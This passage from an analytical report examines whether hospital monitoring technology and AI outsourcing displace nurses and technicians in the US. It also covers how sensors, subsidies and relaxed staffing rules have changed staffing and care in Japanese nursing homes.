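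Nurses who receive alarms directly may also find it harder to concentrate on other work. *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, an interview study, describes nurses who kept part of their attention on the monitor even while caring for a patient, because they were afraid of missing a change. Intensive care nurses usually have one or two patients, while a ward nurse with five has more tracings to worry about and is more often in another room.

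The technicians also do work that no monitoring software can take over. Mercy Health's *Telemetry Monitor Technician*, an advertisement for the Springfield job, lists helping nurses with patient care, fetching supplies, taking specimens to the lab, collecting blood and doing clerical work. Unless the hospital gives these tasks to someone else, nurses will have to do them. The change could therefore cut technician posts and total paid hours while adding to the workload of nurses, the staff hospitals find hardest to recruit.

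### Montefiore and the insurance nurses

Another dispute, at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, New York, is often mentioned alongside Springfield but did not involve monitoring. On 12 July 2026 the hospital eliminated 12 registered nursing posts and gave the work to Datavant, a health data company. The nurses did utilization review, which means showing insurers that a patient's care is medically necessary. They also handled insurers' questions and appealed when an insurer refused to pay, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), an article critical of both the hospital and the union.

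The New York State Nurses Association says Montefiore replaced 12 nurses with AI. According to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), the hospital called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, told The Guardian that the job often involved complex discussions about medicines and discharge plans. Both descriptions could be accurate, because preparing a routine claim is mostly paperwork, but contesting a refusal for an unusual patient takes clinical knowledge.

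The hospital cut 12 posts, but some of the nurses may keep working there. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that their contract lets them use their seniority to apply for other posts at the hospital, and that some have chosen to retire instead.

It is also unclear how much of the work the software does. In a second formal complaint, the nurses said they suspected managers of doing union members' work that Datavant was supposed to cover. If they are right, some of the work has shifted to managers instead of disappearing. Datavant's staff may be doing some of it too. Calling this substitution would require knowing how many hours the managers and the contractor spend on the work.

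### What contracts and laws protect

The Montefiore nurses had won protections against AI months earlier, after a 41-day strike. Jacobin quotes two clauses of the resulting contract. If AI reduces staffing or interferes with members' ability to care for patients, the hospital must meet the union to "avoid those impacts". The hospital also may not require nurses to use AI that conflicts with or overrides their reasonable clinical decisions.

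The first clause requires a meeting but not the union's agreement. The union's first complaint was that the hospital gave the nurses 45 days' notice without a meeting, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). Montefiore's executives reply that they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. If an arbitrator accepted that, a hospital could avoid the clause by hiring a contractor and asking little about its technology. The second clause protects the judgement of nurses who still have the job but does little for those whose work has moved elsewhere.

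A stronger clause would apply whenever an outside company or new technology replaces union members' work, so it would also cover Springfield, where nobody has established that the new system uses AI. Peter Lazes and Paul Clark of Penn State University told Jacobin that unions should bargain for members to be involved in a new system from the first discussions until it is in use. Nurses at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare have also secured AI protections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*. But a union speaker quoted in the article said that hospitals do not always tell nurses about new AI, even when a contract requires it.

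American laws protect the title of nurse more than nurses' jobs. Since January 2026, Oregon's House Bill 2748 has barred AI agents and other nonhuman entities from using titles such as registered nurse, and California's Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. A hospital could comply with both laws and still replace nurses with software, as long as the software wasn't presented as a nurse or other licensed professional.

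Staffing rules are more of an obstacle. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have a registered nurse immediately available when a patient needs one. California requires one licensed nurse for every four patients on telemetry wards and counts only nurses who provide direct care, so a hospital there can't use software to meet that ratio. Neither rule protects telemetry technicians, video observers or nurses who deal with insurers.

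## Monitoring devices in Japanese nursing homes

Unlike California, Japan has since 2024 let some care homes employ fewer carers than the law usually requires if they use monitoring technology and meet other conditions. Researchers have studied how staffing in Japanese nursing homes changed as the homes bought sensors and other equipment.

### Why Japan is a good test

People aged 65 and over made up 29.3% of Japan's population in 2024. Prefectures expect to need 2.72 million care workers by 2040, 570,000 more than the 2.15 million who did the job in 2022, according to the health ministry's *テクノロジー等を活用した介護現場における生産性向上の重要性とその施策について* (2026), a set of slides on technology in care. The shortage would equal this gap only if the workforce stayed at its 2022 size, and the workforce could shrink. In 2022 about 63,000 more people left care work than entered it, according to Mihara's *介護の「生産性向上」を巡る論点と今後の展望*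 (2024), an analysis for the NLI Research Institute.

The Japanese government wants the care sector to become at least 20% more efficient by 2040. If a fifth fewer workers could then provide the same care, Japan would need about 2.18 million care workers, close to the number it had in 2022.

Homes cannot solve staff shortages by raising prices to fund better wages, because the government sets their prices. Care workers earned an average of ¥965 an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was ¥902. Special nursing homes, where most residents stay for the rest of their lives, are about 97% full. A home with too few carers and no spare beds has good reason to look for equipment that makes the work lighter.

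The law requires one carer or nurse, counted in full-time equivalents, for every three residents. Most homes have more. Special nursing homes average 2.2 residents per worker, according to the health ministry's sector overview, *介護老人福祉施設・地域密着型介護老人福祉施設入所者生活介護* (2026).

Public money pays for much of the equipment. Since 2015 the central government has given the 47 prefectures funds they can use to subsidise "care robots", among other things. In 2017 a subsidy typically covered half the price of a device, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000). The current national scheme covers four-fifths of the cost.

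Officials call any device a robot if it senses something, makes a decision and acts on it. A monitoring robot may be a bed sensor that alerts staff when a resident gets up or falls. To count officially as a monitoring robot, a device needs sensors and a communication link but not machine learning. The two studies below group devices by what they do and do not separate those that use machine learning.

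### Homes with and without robots in 2017

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a national survey of 857 nursing homes. It appeared in August in the first issue of *Health Affairs Review*, a different journal from *Health Affairs*, which published the study of American primary care practices.

In 2017, 26% of the homes had at least one robot. Monitoring devices were the most common, in 14.9% of homes, followed by equipment for lifting residents (7.7%), aids that help residents move, wash or use the toilet (5.3%) and communication robots (2.8%).

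Homes with robots had an average of 47.7 care workers, 18% more than the 40.4 in homes without them. The homes with robots were also larger and managed differently. For example, 68% had a human resources manager, compared with 58% of the others, and 59% were trying to keep staff by improving pay, compared with 45%. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, residents' frailty and local conditions, homes with robots had only 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses. The difference in care workers could be due to chance.

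Even this adjusted comparison can mislead, because no survey records everything about a manager. A manager may buy robots because they cannot find staff, which would make robots appear to reduce staffing. An ambitious manager may buy robots and hire more people at the same time, which would make robots appear to increase staffing.

### Using planned subsidies as an instrument

An instrumental variable offers a way round this problem. It makes some homes more likely to buy robots but has no other connection with how many staff they employ. Eggleston and colleagues used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by its number of nursing homes. The plans ranged from none to 1.16 robots per home, averaging 0.21. A generous plan made robots cheaper to buy, and a home's manager had no say in it.

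The method has two steps. The first measures how much the plans affected buying. In the study, a prefecture that planned one extra robot for every four homes had a share of homes with robots about 11 percentage points higher. The second step compares staffing between generous and less generous prefectures. Suppose homes in an ungenerous prefecture have 40 care workers on average, and those in a generous one have 41.2. Only 11 homes in 100 have a robot because of the more generous plan, so the method credits the whole difference to them:

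Extra care workers per home = 1.2 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 11

That is about 27% more care workers, close to what the study found. (The staffing numbers are invented. The researchers' calculation covers all the prefectures at once and adjusts for the same characteristics as the simple comparison.)

| | Adjusted simple comparison | Using planned subsidies | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +28% | +13% to +42% |
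| Nurses | +7% | +39% | +14% to +63% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% | +5% to +46% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% | −32% to +16% |
| Homes reporting trouble keeping staff | −2 points | −26 points | −2 to −50 points |

The ranges are for the subsidy method and come from the study's margins of error. All of the increase was among non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts, often work part-time and receive fewer benefits. Homes employed about 12 non-regular care workers on average, and the researchers estimate that robots roughly doubled that number.

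Eggleston and colleagues think the subsidy method gives larger effects because homes that struggled to hire were more likely to buy robots, which hid the benefit in the simple comparison. They may be right, but the method also magnifies any error. In the invented example, if something other than robots caused half a worker of the 1.2 difference, the estimate would fall from 11 extra workers to about six.

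The subsidies came from a fund that prefectures could also spend on other improvements to care, including recruitment, so a prefecture with a big robot plan may simply have been more active in helping its homes. The researchers checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets. They also adjusted for whether a prefecture paid to attract workers or improve buildings, but not for how much it spent on this. They got similar results using the plans for 2016.

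The size of these effects is also hard to believe, though their direction is more credible. An average home had 80 staff, so a 26% increase would mean that buying a few devices added about 21 people. About a third of homes reported trouble keeping staff, so a fall of 26 percentage points would nearly eliminate the problem among homes that bought robots because of the subsidies. Care worker turnover was lower in homes with robots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

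The researchers had a single year of staffing data and compared homes in different places. They could not follow any home over time, because the survey does not link its answers from one year to the next. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford research centre where Eggleston works, overstates this evidence in describing a comparison of "staffing trends" that could "confidently isolate" the effect of the technology.

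### More people, but perhaps not more hours

The survey records whether staff work full-time or part-time, but not their hours, so a home can employ more people without providing more care. For example, a hypothetical home with 30 full-time care workers on 40 hours a week and 12 part-time workers on 20 hours provides 1,440 hours of work a week. If it buys sensors, loses two full-time workers and doubles its part-time staff to 24, its number of care workers rises by 24%, from 42 to 52. If the part-time workers still do 20 hours, total hours rise by 11%, to 1,600. If they average 13 hours and 20 minutes, total hours stay at 1,440.

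A home's income makes the second outcome more likely than the first. Prices are fixed, most beds are full, and revenue did not grow significantly faster in homes with robots. A home could hardly afford a quarter more staff on the same income unless the new staff worked short hours. Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on full-time equivalents may be neutral and leave open whether staff hours per resident rose or fell.

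Special nursing homes in the same survey had 1.2 residents for each carer or nurse, compared with the ministry's average of 2.2. Most of the gap probably comes from the survey counting each part-time worker as one person rather than as a fraction of a full-time post, although the figures are also from different years and samples.

More part-time work could still be an advantage. Sensors might make it easier to split the work into short shifts for people who cannot work full days or nights, such as parents of young children. The Japan Nursing Association has encouraged part-time work to reduce stress. But the extra part-time staff have less secure jobs with fewer benefits, and someone has to organise their handovers.

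It is also unclear how much of any effect comes from monitoring. The main analysis combines all types of robot, and fewer than 6 in 10 of the homes with robots had monitoring devices. A machine that lifts residents out of bed may do more than a sensor to keep a carer with a bad back in the job. In a survey of care workers in Japan, 14.3% of those who had left the job named lower back pain as a reason.

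Workers report modest relief from the sensors. In a government survey cited by Eggleston and her colleagues, 42% of workers who had used monitoring devices said the devices reduced mental strain, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

### The same homes in 2020 and 2022

Three of the four researchers had already studied a later period with better data in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in *Labour Economics* in January 2025). They surveyed the same homes in 2020 and 2022, so they could see whether a home's staffing changed as it bought more devices.

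Staffing rose with the number of robots, and the link was strongest for monitoring devices and for non-regular carers. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring devices in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 extra carers or nurses. This is far below the 11 or 12 extra care workers in the 2017 study. That figure is for having any robot rather than having more of them, but an extra worker or so is much easier to believe.

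Comparing a home with its own past removes fixed differences such as its location, but not the effects of changes that happen at the same time, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, the worst of which fell within the survey period. A home that is expanding may also buy sensors and hire staff for the same reason. Consistent with this, homes with more monitoring or lifting robots also had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. Suppose a home with 70 residents and 40 carers adds two residents and 1.2 carers. It still has about 1.75 residents per carer, so each resident gets the same share of a carer. The sensors stretched the staff if they made the expansion possible, but they may have had no effect if the home was going to expand anyway.

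The quality of care seems to have improved. Homes used physical restraints less and had fewer pressure sores as they adopted robots, especially monitoring devices. Night staff who know when a restless resident gets up have less reason to restrain him, and those who spend less time checking rooms have more time to turn residents who cannot move by themselves. The study does not establish that either happened, but Lee and colleagues found that carers shifted their effort to what the researchers call "human touch" work as robots did a larger share of certain tasks.

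However, residents in homes with mobility robots had more falls. These robots help residents walk or get to the toilet, so they may lead frail people to attempt more by themselves. Combining results for all types of robot can hide such differences.

### The bonus for homes that use technology

In April 2024 Japan added two monthly bonuses to the fees it pays care homes. The health ministry's *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進* (2026), slides for the committee that reviews those fees, sets out the conditions. The lower bonus is 10 points per resident a month and the upper one is 100, with a point normally worth ¥10. A home with 70 residents would get ¥7,000 or ¥70,000 a month, enough for about 7 or 73 hours of a carer's time at the average hourly pay of 2017.

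A nursing home can qualify for the lower bonus without monitoring devices. It has to use only one of three technologies: monitoring devices, headsets or similar tools for staff to talk to each other, or software for care records. It must also have a committee on safety, quality and workload, and send the ministry data once a year on residents' wellbeing, staff hours and leave.

The upper bonus requires much more. The home must use all three technologies, with a monitoring device in every room and a headset for every carer, although residents can ask to have the device turned off. It must divide tasks sensibly, for example by giving bed-making and meal service to assistants. Its data must show that residents' wellbeing has not worsened, that total working hours and overtime have fallen, and that staff take at least as much leave as before. It must also measure staff stress and how staff spend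 their time.

| Type of home, April 2026 | Homes | Lower bonus | Upper bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 8,565 | 50.3% | 4.3% |
| Geriatric health facilities, for rehabilitation | 4,081 | 46.1% | 4.5% |
| Private homes with care ("specified facilities") | 6,117 | 35.6% | 14.6% |

About half of special nursing homes use some technology and report on it, but fewer than one in twenty have the full set of technology and evidence that it reduced working hours. The technology did not necessarily fail in the other homes, many of which may have been unable to afford a sensor in every room or may have judged the paperwork not worth the money. In the time study, staff record their activity in ten-minute blocks, choosing from 24 categories.

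In a ministry survey in autumn 2025, 47.2% of residential and short-stay services had monitoring devices, up from 30.0% in 2022. Only about a third of the services contacted replied. Mihara cites a survey of 659 facilities in which 75.3% had them, so the share depends heavily on which homes answer.

Since June 2026, residential homes that hold either technology bonus have been able to claim extra money for wages, worth about ¥7,000 a month per care worker, according to the health ministry's *介護職員等処遇改善加算の拡充*, an outline of the new rules on care workers' pay. Homes can also qualify in other ways, such as by belonging to an approved network of welfare organisations. The wage money gives homes a stronger reason to buy the equipment than the bonus does, but it also means that homes with technology will tend to pay better than those without. If they keep their staff longer, researchers will find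 it hard to tell whether the sensors or the wages were responsible.

### Fewer staff at night

Monitoring devices change night work most directly. The health ministry reports that sensors save each night worker 17 minutes of direct care and rounds. Night workers still have to answer the alerts, wash residents and change bedding.

The staffing rules allow a much larger cut in night hours than the time saved. Since 2024, most geriatric health facilities can have an average of 1.6 workers on duty at night instead of two if every resident has a sensor, every night worker uses a headset and at least one worker is always present. Special nursing homes have had a similar exemption since 2021. Over a ten-hour night, the change reduces paid hours from 20 to 16. Two workers who each save 17 minutes save 34 minutes in total, about a seventh of the four hours removed.

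The rest has to come from time when the second worker was not busy. Night workers are there partly in case something happens, and a sensor may make it safer for one person to wait alone for some of the night. It does not help when two residents fall at once, or when lifting a resident takes two people. The ministry requires homes to try the arrangement for at least three months, have staff who live nearby on call for emergencies, and keep making in-person visits to residents who need them.

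### The 0.9 rule and the trials behind it

The other change applies only to the private homes with care. For those that meet the conditions, the ministry's text lowers the minimum total staffing from one full-time equivalent carer or nurse for every three residents to 0.9. A home with 60 residents could go from 20 full-time posts to 18. Most of the homes in the studies by Eggleston, Lee and their colleagues were special nursing homes, which this rule does not cover.

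To qualify, a home must use the same three technologies as for the upper bonus and run a trial of at least three months. Its data must then show four things:

- carers spend a larger share of their working time on residents' care;
- residents are no less satisfied;
- total hours and overtime have fallen;
- staff are under no more mental strain.

These conditions are stricter than anything in the American or British cases, and they amount to a legal definition of stretching staff without harming care. Their weakness is that a home must keep to the ordinary minimum during the trial, so its evidence comes from months when it had at least one worker for every three residents. The home must report again after it moves to the lower staffing level, when any problem would appear.

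Few homes are near the old limit. Private homes with care had an average of 2.6 residents per worker in 2023, or about 23 full-time posts for 60 residents. A home that wants 23 carers but can find only 21 gains nothing from lowering the minimum to 18. The lower minimum matters for homes already close to 20 carers, whose managers may have to turn residents away when a carer resigns.

The idea came from a care company belonging to a large insurance group, Mihara reports. In December 2021 it presented a model home to the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, where technology had cut time spent on meal service, laundry and records. It asked for trials that might justify a looser standard, perhaps one worker for every four residents. The health ministry ran the trials in 2022 and 2023:

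| Trial | Homes | Residents per worker before | Residents per worker after | Full-time posts for 60 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12, all run by one company | 2.49 | 2.88 | 24.1 → 20.8 |
| 2023 | 5, run by three companies | 2.73 | 2.86 | 22.0 → 21.0 |

These are the clearest Japanese figures on whether monitoring replaces staff, because they count full-time equivalents instead of people. The homes cared for the same number of residents with 14% fewer posts in the first trial and 5% fewer in the second. The ministry also found less strain on staff and more satisfaction. The larger cut came from a single company, and the smaller one may be a better guide to what other operators could manage.

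In both trials, however, the homes ended with more staff on average than the old minimum required. They averaged 2.88 and 2.86 residents per worker, while the new rule permits 3.33. The trials support the claim that a well-staffed home can use technology to manage with somewhat fewer staff, but they are weak evidence that a home already at the minimum can safely go below it.

Probably few homes can use the rule. In April 2026, 892 private homes with care received the upper bonus, which has much the same conditions on equipment and division of tasks. A home that met the conditions for the lower minimum would normally qualify for the bonus too, so roughly 892 homes at most could be using the lower minimum.

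### Objections from care homes and families

Much of the care sector opposed loosening the standard. In February 2022 the national association of special nursing homes told the council that under a looser standard, homes would be unable to hold required committees and training, and staff would be unable to take their paid leave. These activities are easy to overlook in a time study of care, but staff need paid hours for them. The final rules partly address this objection by setting conditions on breaks and leave.

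Others disliked the word "productivity". At a ministry committee in July 2022, a representative of the same association said that the sector felt strong resistance to it, although he did not object to improving how homes work. In 2023 the head of an association for people with dementia and their families said the word made residents seem like objects. The ministry later removed it from the main heading of its plans for the 2024 fees.

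Mihara thinks the ministry and carers misunderstand each other because the ministry is planning for the smaller workforce it expects in 2040, while carers can barely cover their shifts now and hear a plan to take someone away. He supports reducing paperwork and other work done away from residents, but expects Japan will eventually have to choose between protecting the quality of care and relaxing the staffing standards.

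Officials say they want to free time for residents and make the job bearable, not cut staff. Yet the Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard*, a government website that tracks progress in the sector, uses the staffing ratio as one measure of productivity gains. A home that loses a carer and cannot replace her therefore counts as more productive on that measure.

Since then, the pressure has been to loosen the conditions. In February 2026 the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council called for a simpler time study, with perhaps three categories instead of 24, and for allowances when hours rise because a month has more working days or residents fall ill. The simpler study would reduce work for staff with little downside. The allowances are fair in principle, but they make it easier for a home to explain away an unwelcome result.

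The council also wants the ministry to reconsider the requirement that carers spend a larger share of their time on residents' care. Its concern is that automatic bed-turning equipment and special showers reduce the time a carer needs to turn or wash someone, so a home that uses them could fail the requirement. The ministry is to run trials and decide by the end of the 2029 financial year. A resident might well prefer a machine that turns him gently at night to a carer who wakes him. But the requirement is the only one of the four conditions that obliges a home to spend the time it saves on its residents. Without it, a home could use better equipment to provide the same washing and turning with fewer carers.
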